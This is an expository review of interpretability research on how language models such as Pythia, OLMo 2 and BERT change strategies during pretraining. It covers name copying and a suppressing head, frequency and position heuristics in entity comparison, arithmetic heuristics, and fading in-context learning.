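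Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied this task in Pythia earlier, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, and did not report the dip. They described performance as "generally non-decreasing" once a model begins to learn a task, which is compatible with the dip because the dip comes before that point. They considered circuits from early checkpoints mostly meaningless, since the models could not yet do the task, and began analyzing the algorithm only after every type of component had appeared. The heads that copy the correct name emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000, so starting from a working circuit excludes most of the period in which the models get the answer wrong.

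### Tracing the error to copying

To find which part of the sentence caused the error, Dahiya and Blondin ran Pythia 160M on a matching prompt in which Alice gives the drink. They took the vectors that layers 3 to 5 produced at "Alice" and used them to replace the vectors at the second "John" in the original prompt. This raised the average LD from −0.75 to +0.20 at the floor, but lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training. The internal state at the second "John" therefore harms the model's performance early in training, but the model needs it later.

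Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects, +0.92 at the floor and −4.13 at the end. The change in LD must come from destroying the original state, since the random vectors contained no other name. But the intervention destroys everything at that position, so we can't tell whether the harmful content is the name, the fact that the name is a repeat, or something else.

Information about repetition probably did not cause the error. *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop paper on the same dip, reports that a linear probe classified the second name as a repeat or non-repeat with 99% accuracy, even while the model was failing. The same kind of probe reached about 89% in a model with random parameters, so training accounted for only part of the probe's accuracy. Dahiya and Blondin then subtracted the direction that separates repeats from non-repeats at the 160M model's lowest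 point in accuracy. This should have improved accuracy if the information had caused the error, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% at the strongest setting.

To find attention heads that promote the wrong name, they next replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement helped the correct name. This gave 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model. They fixed these sets before testing them on separate prompts.

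Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt could introduce a new name, which might compete with "John" and make the intervention look successful. Dahiya and Blondin therefore replaced each head's output with a fixed control mean, the head's average output at the last token over many prompts in which no name is repeated. This raised LD at the floor by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. As a check, they assembled 200 other sets of heads with similar attention patterns and outputs. In the 160M model, replacing those sets changed LD by between −0.02 and +0.06, compared with +1.09 for the selected heads on the same prompts.

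The result was less clear in a second 160M model, trained separately to provide a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip. Replacing the selected heads in this model raised LD by only 0.18, and replacing the best of the similar sets used for comparison raised it almost as much.

The control mean shows that the selected heads do harm. To test whether they copy, Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that the heads read. An attention head takes content from earlier tokens in the form of value vectors. For the selected heads only, they replaced the value vectors at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had the other name there. They left the prompt and the second "John" unchanged. In the 160M model, the logit of the original name fell by 2.03 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The logits moved in the same directions at 410M and 1B, but by smaller amounts. This suggests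 that the heads copy the name, because heads that only respond to repetition would have continued to support "John".

A further experiment compared a name's logit when the name filled both positions, either one alone, or neither, to test whether a match between the two mentions raises it further. At every floor, two mentions raised the logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. Ordinary copying could therefore produce the error without any special treatment of repeats, since "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" only once.

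### The suppressing head and its transplant

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already described a head that corrects this kind of error in a fully trained model, GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. On the name task, such heads hurt GPT-2 Small's performance because they lower the logit of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia, where both names are already strong candidates and the heads lower the logit of the one that occurs more often.

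Dahiya and Blondin selected the most important suppressing head at the end of training and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. To find this head, they replaced each head's output in turn with its average and chose the head whose replacement reduced LD most. In the 160M model, this is head 9 of layer 8.

| Step | Share of attention on the second mention | Output projection on the repeated name (negative lowers its logit) |
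|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

Nearly all of the change in attention came within the 1,000 steps after accuracy reached its floor and began to recover. Attention in the corresponding head of the 410M model rose from 0.062 to 0.722 over the same interval but fell to 0.336 by the end of training. The 1B measurements cover only two checkpoints, the floor (0.014) and the end of training (0.527).

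These figures show that the head became active at the right time, but many other components were changing too, so the change in the head may not be what improved the answers. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's mature query, key, value and output parameters, which determine where it attends and what it writes, into the same head of the floor model. They left the rest of the floor model unchanged.

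| Model | LD at the floor | LD after the transplant | LD at the end of training | Share of the total improvement | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered between −5% and 11% of the improvement, so mature parameters do not help in just any head. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 in the 160M floor model raised accuracy only to 36.3%, because the head had not yet learned the operation.

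The transplant succeeded using vectors that the early model's other components computed at step 1,000 or 2,000, so these vectors must already have contained enough information to direct the transplanted head to the repeated name. This agrees with the probe results.

One head accounts for only part of the recovery. At 410M, adding the mature parameters of eight heads that promote the correct name increased the recovered share from 67.9% to 88.1%. In the finished 160M model, when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, LD fell from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy was still 77.7%.

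### Other models and tasks

The head-level account covers only three Pythia models. For larger Pythia models and other model families, Dahiya and Blondin used coarser interventions. They replaced the second name in the prompt, the internal state at that name, or the first MLP's output on the whole prompt. Each replacement removes the repetition or the model's early representation of it.

| Model | What was replaced | Change in LD early in training | Change in LD at the end |
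|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Second name in the prompt | +0.456 | −4.076 |
| Pythia 6.9B | State at the second name | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia 12B | State at the second name | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| GPT-2 Small, first run | Output of the first MLP | +1.123 | −4.081 |
| GPT-2 Small, second run | Output of the first MLP | +1.472 | −4.607 |
| OLMo-1B | State at the second name | +0.045 | −5.137 |

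The values in the last column are unsurprising, because any model that solves the task has to use the second mention, the only thing in the prompt that distinguishes the two names. The positive early values are the evidence for early copying. They were large in both GPT-2 runs, which were trained independently at Stanford, and the head that later suppressed the repeated name had almost no effect at that stage. In OLMo-1B, the early effect was reliably above zero but tiny. That model's accuracy was 43.7% at about 4 billion tokens, the only early checkpoint tested, so it is unclear whether its accuracy dipped lower at some other point.

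The Greater-Than task uses years instead of names. After "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", a model should give more probability to endings above 23 than to the rest. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at "23" with the state from a prompt with a different starting year. At step 1,000, this raised the score, a difference between two probabilities, by 0.08 in the 160M model, 0.10 in the 410M model and 0.32 in the 1B model. At the end of training, it lowered the score by about 0.7 in all three. The 410M model was already above chance at step 1,000, so a component's role can reverse without accuracy ever falling below 50%.

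A factual task came closer to the original pattern. The prompt gives the capitals of two countries, and the model must then repeat the first country's capital. Accuracy was 56.7% at step 512, 8.3% at step 3,000 and 91.7% at the end. A head that suppresses the competing capital in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. But Dahiya and Blondin did not test for copying heads on this task, and they found no reversal on subject–verb agreement.

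### Displaced or counteracted

Accuracy could recover in two ways. The model could stop copying the repeated name, which would displace the early solution, or it could keep copying the name while another component cancels the effect, which would counteract the early solution. Suppose that copying adds 2 to Mary's logit and 3 to John's, so that LD is −1. LD rises to +2 if the model stops copying "John", or if it keeps copying both names and a new head subtracts 3 from John's logit. Accuracy and the model's probabilities are also the same in both cases.

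Some of the interventions support counteraction. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at the first "John" with random vectors, LD in the 160M model rose by 2.15 at the floor and by 2.08 at the end of training. The first mention therefore still supported the wrong name in the finished model, about as strongly as at the floor. The transplant also supports counteraction, because it made the average LD positive by adding suppression without changing any copying head.

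Neither result shows that the original copying heads were still copying at the end, because the random vectors destroyed all the information at the first mention, and other heads could have taken over reading from it. The original heads' role seems to have changed. Replacing their outputs with control means at later checkpoints helped much less and no longer did so consistently. In the original 160M model, the set as a whole eventually began to support the correct answer.

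A smaller benefit does not necessarily mean less copying, though. McDougall and colleagues showed that suppression depends on the presence of a copied prediction. When they removed heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small, the suppressing heads suppressed less, which accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the damage. The same could happen in Pythia. Of the 21 copying heads in the 160M model, 12 are in layers before the suppressing head. Removing them might remove both the copying and much of the suppression, so LD might change little overall even if copying were as strong as before.

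One of the 21 heads can be traced through training. Tigges and colleagues scored heads in the same model on how well they copy names. They found that head 6 of layer 4 began copying after about 4 billion tokens, around the floor, and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, or roughly step 14,000. This head, at least, stopped copying only long after the suppressing head had become active.

Some heads that stop copying remain important to the model. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after its earlier occurrence, in Pythia 1B and two OLMo models. Of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some of the early heads came to attend mainly to the first token of the text, and removing them no longer mattered. Others came to attend to earlier occurrences of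 the current token, and the models still depended on them. This second change might explain why copying heads in Pythia 160M ended up helping, although Tigges and colleagues found no heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token in that model's circuit for the name task.

Most plausibly, counteraction produced the initial recovery and some of the copying heads changed roles later. In the handwriting task, memorization made reading the context redundant, but here copying names remains useful after suppression develops, because the finished model also has to copy "Mary". Its solution combines copying with a correction, much as a bigram prediction can consist of word frequency plus a correction for the previous word. A more direct test would be to remove all the suppressing heads from a finished model at once. If the old copying is intact, the preference for "John" should return.

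### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not explain why training produces copying before suppression. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model has a way of predicting the repeated name, or that the order may come from the training data.

The first possibility is plausible because copying would create the error that trains the suppressing head. When "John" is a wrong continuation, the derivative of the loss with respect to John's logit equals P(John). At a probability of 0.0001, lowering it would barely reduce the loss. At 0.024, the average at the 160M floor, the derivative is 240 times as large. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, by contrast, whichever solution came first reduced the error and slowed the other.

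McDougall and colleagues had listed this as one of three speculative reasons why suppressing heads form, and suggested checking the order of events in saved checkpoints. The order in Pythia is consistent with this reason and with a second, that these heads keep a model from becoming overconfident, since a model has little overconfidence to correct until it makes strong predictions. The third reason doesn't apply to Pythia, because it concerns only models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, and Pythia uses separate matrices.

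To test the second possibility, Dahiya and Blondin trained small models on data they controlled. In the simplest version, each example has three symbols. Usually all three are different and the answer is the last one. In 2% to 10% of examples, the third symbol repeats the first and the answer is the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on these rarer examples before learning them. In nine of the runs, disrupting the repeated symbol improved performance early in training and reduced it later, as in Pythia. A common rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce the whole pattern, at least in a two-layer transformer.

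They also mixed sentences like the one about Mary and John into Wikipedia text and tested an eight-layer model on names that had not appeared in those sentences. How often the sentences occurred affected whether accuracy dipped during training. When they made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy dipped to about 46% and then rose to about 90%. At 30%, accuracy did not dip, but it reached only 75.7%. With none added, the model never learned the task and finished at 28.3%.

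None of this establishes what happened in Pythia. Two more small models, trained on unmodified web text, came to prefer the repeated name but never strongly preferred the correct one, so they reproduced only the first half of the pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model that learns from ordinary text and does come to strongly prefer the correct name. They could then hold back copying during training and see whether suppression still develops.

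## Frequency, position and true value when models compare two entities

In a prompt about Mary and John, a model can use little besides the names' positions and repetition. When a prompt compares two real entities, such as countries, the model can also use information from its training, including how often each name appeared there. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tracks three ways of choosing between two entities over the course of training. A model can choose the entity that appeared more often in its training text, the one in a particular position in the prompt, or the one that really is larger. The first two are heuristics, simple rules that do not solve the task in general.

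### Telling the three strategies apart

Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France 0.55 million, but France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo 2's pretraining text and Brazil 67.3 million times. If a prompt asks which country is larger and names France first, a model would answer France whether it chose the more frequent name or the first one. If the prompt names Brazil first, choosing the more frequent name still gives France, but choosing the first name gives Brazil.

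| Strategy | Answer when France comes first | Answer when Brazil comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more mentioned country | France | France |
| Choose the first name | France | Brazil |
| Choose the last name | Brazil | France |
| Choose the larger country | Brazil | Brazil |

The prompts are unfinished sentences that end with words like "the larger country is". The model's choice is the name with the higher logit at the first token where the two names differ. As with Mary and John, neither name has to be the model's top prediction.

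For other pairs, several strategies give the same answer in both orders. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices over all pairs, separately at each checkpoint:

P(model chooses e₁) = σ(b + w_F log(n₁/n₂) + w_V log(v₁/v₂)).

Here e₁ is the first entity in the prompt, and n₁ and n₂ count the mentions of the two entities in the training text up to that checkpoint. The true values, in this case areas, are v₁ and v₂, and σ is the function that turned logits into probabilities in Nguyen and Reddy's model. The team chose the b, w_F and w_V that best predict the model's choices, correct or not. The value of b is positive if the model prefers the first name and negative if it prefers the second. The team also tried many other features, such as how often the two names occur together and, for questions about area, the countries' populations, but the best fit needed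 only position, frequency and true value.

Every pair appears in both orders to isolate b. Swapping the names reverses the sign of both logarithms, so if the frequency and value terms sum to s in one order, they sum to −s in the other. The totals inside σ are then b + s and b − s, which average to b. Any other preference for a particular entity, such as one caused by how its name splits into tokens, cancels in the same way.

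To measure how much each strategy matters, the researchers refitted the regression without its term and recorded the loss in accuracy, which they call the drop-one accuracy. If the full regression predicts 85% of a model's choices and the regression without frequency predicts 70%, the drop-one accuracy of frequency is 15 percentage points. The strategy with the highest drop-one accuracy defines the dominant phase at that checkpoint.

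This measure understates the influence of frequency and value. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62), so when one of these two terms is missing, the other can partly replace it, while no other term can replace position.

### Small models with controlled training data

To find out what produces the phases, the researchers trained 163-million-parameter transformers from scratch, with three seeds per condition. Each model made two passes over about 1 billion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining text. Models this small did not learn to compare entities from natural text alone, so the researchers replaced a small share of it with synthetic sentences that stated correct comparisons in the same wording as the test.

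| Share of task sentences | Task tokens per pass | Position phase | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.1% | 1 million | short | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | absent | within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase came first in all four conditions and was nearly identical in each. It peaked at step 200 (about 52 million tokens) and had decayed by step 1,000 (about 262 million tokens). The team saved a checkpoint only every 200 steps, so the true peak may have come before step 200.

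The team interprets the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% as a threshold, below which the task sentences reduce the loss too little for the model to abandon its shortcuts. At about 20 tokens per sentence, the lowest dose of 100,000 tokens holds about 5,000 sentences. There are 23,220 pairs of countries, so most pairs never appeared together in a comparison. Ten million tokens hold about half a million sentences, an average of more than 20 per pair.

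With that many sentences, a model could memorize the answers. To check this, the researchers trained a model on data with 1% task sentences, leaving out a random fifth of the pairs. The value feature rose to about the same level on the missing pairs as on the others, so the model had not just memorized pairs. But it may not have learned any areas either. Each country still appeared in comparisons with about 170 others, and a network could use these to rank the countries and get new pairs right. The value feature therefore shows that the model's choices follow the true order, but not how the model arrives at that order.

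In a second experiment, the researchers changed how evenly the training text mentioned the entities. In the 163M models' ordinary training mixture, the most mentioned country was mentioned 6,800 times as often as the least mentioned. They evened out the mentions in the natural text, the task sentences, both or neither, while keeping the share of task sentences at 0.1%. Evening out both reduced the ratio to 11.

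For questions about area and gross domestic product (GDP), the frequency phase was strong whenever the natural text was uneven, much weaker when only the natural text was even, and almost absent when both the natural text and the task sentences were even. The correct comparison also appeared earliest, and became strongest, when both were even. For questions about which of two people was born more recently, the distribution in the task sentences mattered more. The team suggests this is because natural text mentions people less. The most mentioned person had 9,598 mentions and the most mentioned country had 165,998, so task sentences made up a larger share of the training text about people.

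These runs are good evidence that unequal mentions cause the early preference, because a preference for some other property of the names, such as their length, would have remained after mentions were evened out. The evidence on faster learning is weaker. To even out mentions, the researchers had to select different documents, with less about United States politics, for example, and more about Madagascar. They acknowledge that this change in subject matter could itself have had effects. Rare countries were also mentioned much more often than before, which may have helped the models learn about them whether or not a frequency heuristic had been slowing that learning.

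### The phases in OLMo 2

The researchers then applied the same regression to OLMo 2 models, which were not trained on synthetic sentences. They tested 26 checkpoints of each of the four model sizes, with three wordings of every prompt. On country area, all four models briefly relied on frequency at the earliest checkpoints, then on position. The 1B and 7B models never moved from position to comparing the actual areas. The 13B model did so at about 1 trillion tokens and the 32B model at about 400 billion.

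| Model | Correct comparison emerges | Accuracy at the first checkpoint | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | never | 59.8% | 44.3% (693 billion tokens) | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | never | 65.1% | 45.9% (101 billion tokens) | 64.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | about 1 trillion tokens | 66.7% | 53.4% (51 billion tokens) | 74.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | about 400 billion tokens | 56.4% | 54.3% (26 billion tokens) | 84.5% |

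The accuracies are noisy from one checkpoint to the next, but the early decline in the 7B and 13B models makes sense. Choosing the more mentioned country beats guessing, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. Choosing by position is right exactly half the time when every pair appears in both orders. A model that moves from frequency to position therefore gives worse answers than before. (Position alone can't take accuracy below 50%, so something else must also have affected the 1B model.)

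The team suggests that the phases occur in this order because each strategy is harder to learn than the one before but eventually reduces the loss more. That may be true of the correct comparison, but a positional preference increases the loss on these questions. Suppose that a model considers only the two names and gives the first one a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.11 when the first name is right and 2.30 when the second is right, an average of 1.20. A model that gives each name 50% has a loss of 0.69.

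The positional preference more likely comes from the rest of the training text, where a name's place in a sentence helps predict what follows. Results from the small models support this, since the position phase lasted longest in the runs with the fewest task sentences and was absent in those with 1% task sentences. The team leaves open whether the preference depends on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If an explanation of this kind is right, the preference is a side effect of learning other things, not a better solution to the same task that displaces frequency, and it lasts until training corrects it.

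The preferred position also varies. At 84 billion tokens, position had a drop-one accuracy of 32.7 for the 32B model on the birth-year question. The model chose the second name in both orders for 72.5% of pairs, and the first name in both orders for only 0.1%. At 1 trillion tokens, the same model tended to choose the second name when comparing universities' founding years, but the first when comparing films' box-office takings. "Position" therefore covers at least two opposite rules, and the regression does not show that they have the same cause.

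Even at the checkpoint with the strong positional preference, the 32B model chose the right person in both orders for 19.5% of pairs and the wrong person in both for 7.9%. So when order did not decide the answer, the model was right more than twice as often as it was wrong. It already had some tendency to favour the correct answer, but for most pairs this was too weak to override the positional preference.

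To see how general the phases are, the researchers tested the 32B model on nine comparisons of countries, US states, people, films and universities. Each comparison had two versions, one asking for the larger value and one for the smaller. At the first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency dominated in 15 of the 18 versions. Later, the model skipped a phase on many tasks, and on some even this model never reached the correct comparison, but the phases that did appear mostly came in the same order.

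Eight of the 15 versions asked for the smaller value, for which the more mentioned entity is usually the wrong answer. The team concludes that the early phase reflects the frequency of names and not partial knowledge of the task. If a model favours "France" whether the prompt asks for the larger or the smaller country, it may only be giving frequent tokens more probability, as models do in the unigram phase. However, drop-one accuracy doesn't show whether the model favours the more or the less mentioned entity. It would be just as high if the model chose the less mentioned entity when asked for the smaller one, which would be a sensible guess. The sign of w_F in each version would show which entity the model favours.

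### The first 1,000 steps

The frequency phase was weaker in OLMo 2 than in the small models. The team suspected that the phase peaked before the first public checkpoint, which for the 1B model is at step 1,000. So they retrained the 1B model from initialization for 1,000 steps with the official recipe and tested it every 200 steps.

| Task | Step 200 | Step 600 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State area | frequency (21.3) | frequency (12.4) | frequency (8.3) |
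| University founding year | frequency (7.9) | frequency (2.8) | frequency (10.1) |
| University endowment | frequency (7.7) | frequency (6.3) | frequency (5.7) |
| Student population | frequency (5.6) | frequency (5.6) | frequency (6.8) |
| Person's birth year | frequency (5.6) | frequency (9.2) | frequency (5.4) |
| Country area | frequency (5.2) | frequency (7.1) | frequency (6.0) |
| Film release year | frequency (0.6) | frequency (1.4) | frequency (0.8) |
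| State population | value (1.9) | value (1.8) | value (1.3) |
| Film box office | value (1.6) | value (2.2) | value (4.2) |

Each entry gives the dominant feature and its drop-one accuracy. Frequency was dominant at every test on seven of the nine tasks, so the frequency phase begins before the public checkpoints. Only state area shows the expected early peak followed by a clear decline. The team dismisses the two results where true value was dominant as noise, because the 1B model is poor at these tasks even at the end of training. That is reasonable, but the same argument applies to film release years, where frequency's drop-one accuracy never exceeded 2.0, so it is safer to count six tasks than seven.

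The rerun also shows that the length of the phase varies greatly between models. In the 163M models, frequency had stopped mattering by 262 million tokens. In the 1B model it was still dominant on most tasks after 2.1 billion tokens, and in the 32B model after 9 billion. The models train on different numbers of tokens per step, which explains part of this variation, but not why the phase was over by step 1,000 in the 163M models and still present at that step in the 1B and 32B models.

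### Whether the frequency heuristic disappears

Drop-one accuracy can fall even when a model still uses frequency. The regression predicts which name wins, and a strong preference for one position can decide that by itself. Suppose that frequency adds 0.5 in favour of France. With b = 0, the model chooses France in both orders. With b = 2, it chooses whichever name comes first, so removing the frequency term does not reduce the regression's accuracy, although frequency still adds 0.5. The name task raised the same problem, since a model can counteract a heuristic without losing it. Predicting the difference between the two names' logits, instead of only the choice, would show whether frequency's contribution had shrunk.

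The small models retained some frequency bias. Even late in training, they were more accurate on pairs where the text mentioned the correct entity more often than the incorrect one. Part of this gap may arise because area and frequency are correlated. A country that is larger despite having fewer mentions will often be only slightly larger, and close comparisons are harder for any method. Asking which country is smaller in the same pairs would control for this, since it reverses the correct answer without changing the difference in area.

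Finished models still favour well-known entities. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including the 1B, 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, on ten attributes such as river length. They selected questions so that an entity's popularity, its position, its association with words like "longest" and the model's own knowledge of the numbers varied independently. Models of every size were between 1.1 and 1.25 times as likely to be right when the entity with the higher value was also the more popular one, judged by page views rather than mentions in the training data. Position was the strongest shortcut in all ten models. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as accurate when the entity with the higher value was in the position the model favoured.

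Half of these prompts asked for the lower value. A plain preference for famous names would help on one half and hurt on the other, so its effects should largely cancel out. The remaining bias looks more like an inference that famous things have higher values, which requires the model to take account of whether the prompt asks for the higher or lower one. If early models favour the more mentioned name regardless of the question, as reported in the entity-comparison study, then the bias in finished models is a different heuristic that uses similar information.

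Lehmann and colleagues also cast doubt on the claim that small models lack the capacity to learn the comparison. They asked each model for the two numbers separately. In all ten models, comparing those numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than asking the model to compare the entities directly. The 7B Mistral and 8B Llama models stated more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared entities less well. Larger models may therefore do better because they use their knowledge more when comparing, rather than because they know more. Models of all sizes relied more on their own numbers when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

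### What a value feature can hide

The regressions describe the models' choices but don't locate the components that produce them. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) intervened on fully trained models doing a related task. They asked the models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The correct method is to convert both to the same unit. A cruder method adds up two separate cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger. In this example the cues conflict, because 110 cm has the bigger number and 1.2 m has the bigger unit.

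The team used regressions to predict how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preferred one answer. Among pairs of nearly equal metric lengths, two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76% of the variance, while the true difference (on a logarithmic scale) explained only 2%. Across all metric lengths, the true difference explained 69%, which could be mistaken for evidence of correct comparison. Changing the parts of the model's internal state that carried the number and unit cues also shifted its answers more than changing the parts aligned with the alternatives.

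A similar combination of cues could explain the last phase of entity comparison. The correct comparison counts as dominant when true values best predict the model's choices, but several rough cues that usually agree with the true values would produce the same result. The test on quantities suggests checking this by repeating the regression at late OLMo 2 checkpoints using only pairs with similar values. The entity-comparison study did not intervene on the models' internal states. Its interventions on training data are causal evidence about where the frequency phase comes from, but only at 163 million parameters, and the team says it cannot establish the same for larger models.

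### A frequency effect that grows in Pythia

In Pythia, a different link, between frequency and accuracy, becomes stronger during training. Biderman and colleagues asked the models to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50. For each first number, they compared accuracy with how often the number had occurred in the training data up to the checkpoint being tested. They did the same with trivia questions. They report a "phase change" after step 65,000 (about 136 billion tokens), when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show a correlation between accuracy and frequency that is largely absent from smaller models.

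Their own multiplication results show a more gradual change. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of first numbers when the prompt includes four solved examples.

| Step | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
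| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

In the two larger models, the gap was already wide at step 39,000. In the 12B model, it grew by 34 points up to step 65,000 and by 29 points afterwards, so these figures don't show a turning point at step 65,000. The gap also depended on the prompt. Without solved examples, it never exceeded 11 points in the 2.8B model but reached 42 points in the 12B model.

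In multiplication, frequency predicts whether a model's answer is right, rather than which answer it chooses, as in entity comparison. A model that cannot multiply at all fails on common and rare numbers alike. An accuracy gap opens as the model learns to handle common numbers first, and would close if rare ones caught up. Common numbers such as 10 may also be easier to multiply by, which would widen the gap. A late frequency effect of this kind is a sign of uneven learning, not of a heuristic returning.

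Recall of facts follows the same course in an older OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer of each fact. The logarithm of this count correlated weakly with the probability of correct recall at 20 billion and 41 billion training tokens. The correlation was 0.95 at about 125 billion tokens and 0.93 at 1.7 trillion.

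### Arithmetic heuristics that persist

Heuristics can also be the lasting solution in arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four fully trained models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". They found that many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers. They found no general procedure like the column subtraction taught in schools. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. No single neuron's pattern identifies the answer, 158, but together the neurons can give it the highest logit.

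To find out whether these heuristics had replaced an earlier method, the team examined Pythia 6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 (about 48 billion tokens) to the end of training. The neurons that implement heuristics in the finished model took on their roles gradually. Averaged across checkpoints, those already in place accounted for 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution to accuracy. The rest came from neurons that later lost their roles, so some individual rules changed while the general method stayed the same.

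The researchers then removed heuristic neurons that matched each prompt. Removing 25 per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, while removing the same number of randomly chosen important neurons lowered it much less. If another mechanism had been producing the early answers, accuracy should not have fallen so far at the early checkpoints. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the heuristics were the main mechanism throughout and did not replace an earlier one.

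That conclusion covers only the period after the model could already do arithmetic. The team started at step 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint they examined that performed well, and they tested only prompts that the model answered correctly. Both choices would have excluded an early solution that gave mostly wrong answers, like copying the repeated name. Testing the wrong answers at earlier checkpoints would show whether arithmetic has such a stage too. Those answers might, for instance, follow the frequency of the numbers or repeat a number from the prompt.

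## Whether in-context learning fades during real pretraining

The heuristics that Pythia uses for arithmetic lasted once the model had learned them. In-context learning is a closer test of whether the toy results carry over to language models, because it is the solution that faded in the handwriting task. It mostly persists in real pretraining. Pythia and OLMo models keep copying repeated material, and Pythia models get better at learning tasks from examples until training ends. Early in training, BERT models and one Pythia model could also handle words whose embeddings meant nothing to the model, but they later lost this narrower ability, although the test may exaggerate the loss.

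### Replacing a word with a random vector

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, distinguish two kinds of in-context learning by changing token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. In conditional in-context learning, their name for the ordinary kind, the model succeeds on a prompt with its normal embeddings. In structural in-context learning, the model still succeeds when a random vector replaces the embedding of one or more words. The random vector contains nothing the model has learned about the word, so the model must rely on the rest of the prompt. English speakers do something similar when they infer from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun.

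Their main test uses the MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models with different seeds and saved checkpoints. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. At each checkpoint, the team trained a separate linear probe for every layer to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary annotated sentences. They then applied the probes to short sentences like "The dog is happy", with different kinds of words in place of "dog" and "happy".

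| Set | Words in the slots | What gives the right part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Head | the 1,500 most frequent nouns and adjectives | memory or context |
| Tail | the 1,500 least frequent nouns and adjectives | memory or context |
| Head switch, tail switch | the same words in each other's slots ("The happy is dog") | memory and context disagree |
| Random token | random vectors | context only |

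In layer 7, where the probe did best on ordinary text, its accuracy on random vectors, averaged over three seeds, spiked early in training and fell to chance by the end. The middle layers showed the clearest rise, while the first and last layers stayed near chance throughout. The probe increasingly classified switched words by the word itself instead of its position, so it labeled "happy" an adjective even in the noun slot.

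Anand and colleagues conclude that ordinary in-context learning also decays, but more slowly. Their evidence is that the difference in accuracy between layer 7, which has access to the context, and the embeddings, which don't, shrank to almost nothing, and shrank faster for frequent words. But this difference can shrink even if the model loses no in-context learning. If layer 7 scored 95% throughout while the embeddings improved from 60% to 94%, the difference would fall from 35 points to 1, even though layer 7 might be using the context exactly as before. The result therefore shows only that context became redundant for this task, which is the first half of displacement in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

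The fall in probe performance on random vectors has a similar weakness as evidence, because a separate probe is trained at each checkpoint. Early in training, a probe can only use information the layers have inferred from context. Once the embeddings separate nouns from adjectives, a probe trained on real words can rely on that difference instead, and it will then fail on random vectors even if layer 7 still represents the word's position. Training a probe on sentences with random vectors at every checkpoint would show whether the contextual information had disappeared.

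### Syllogisms with an unseen term

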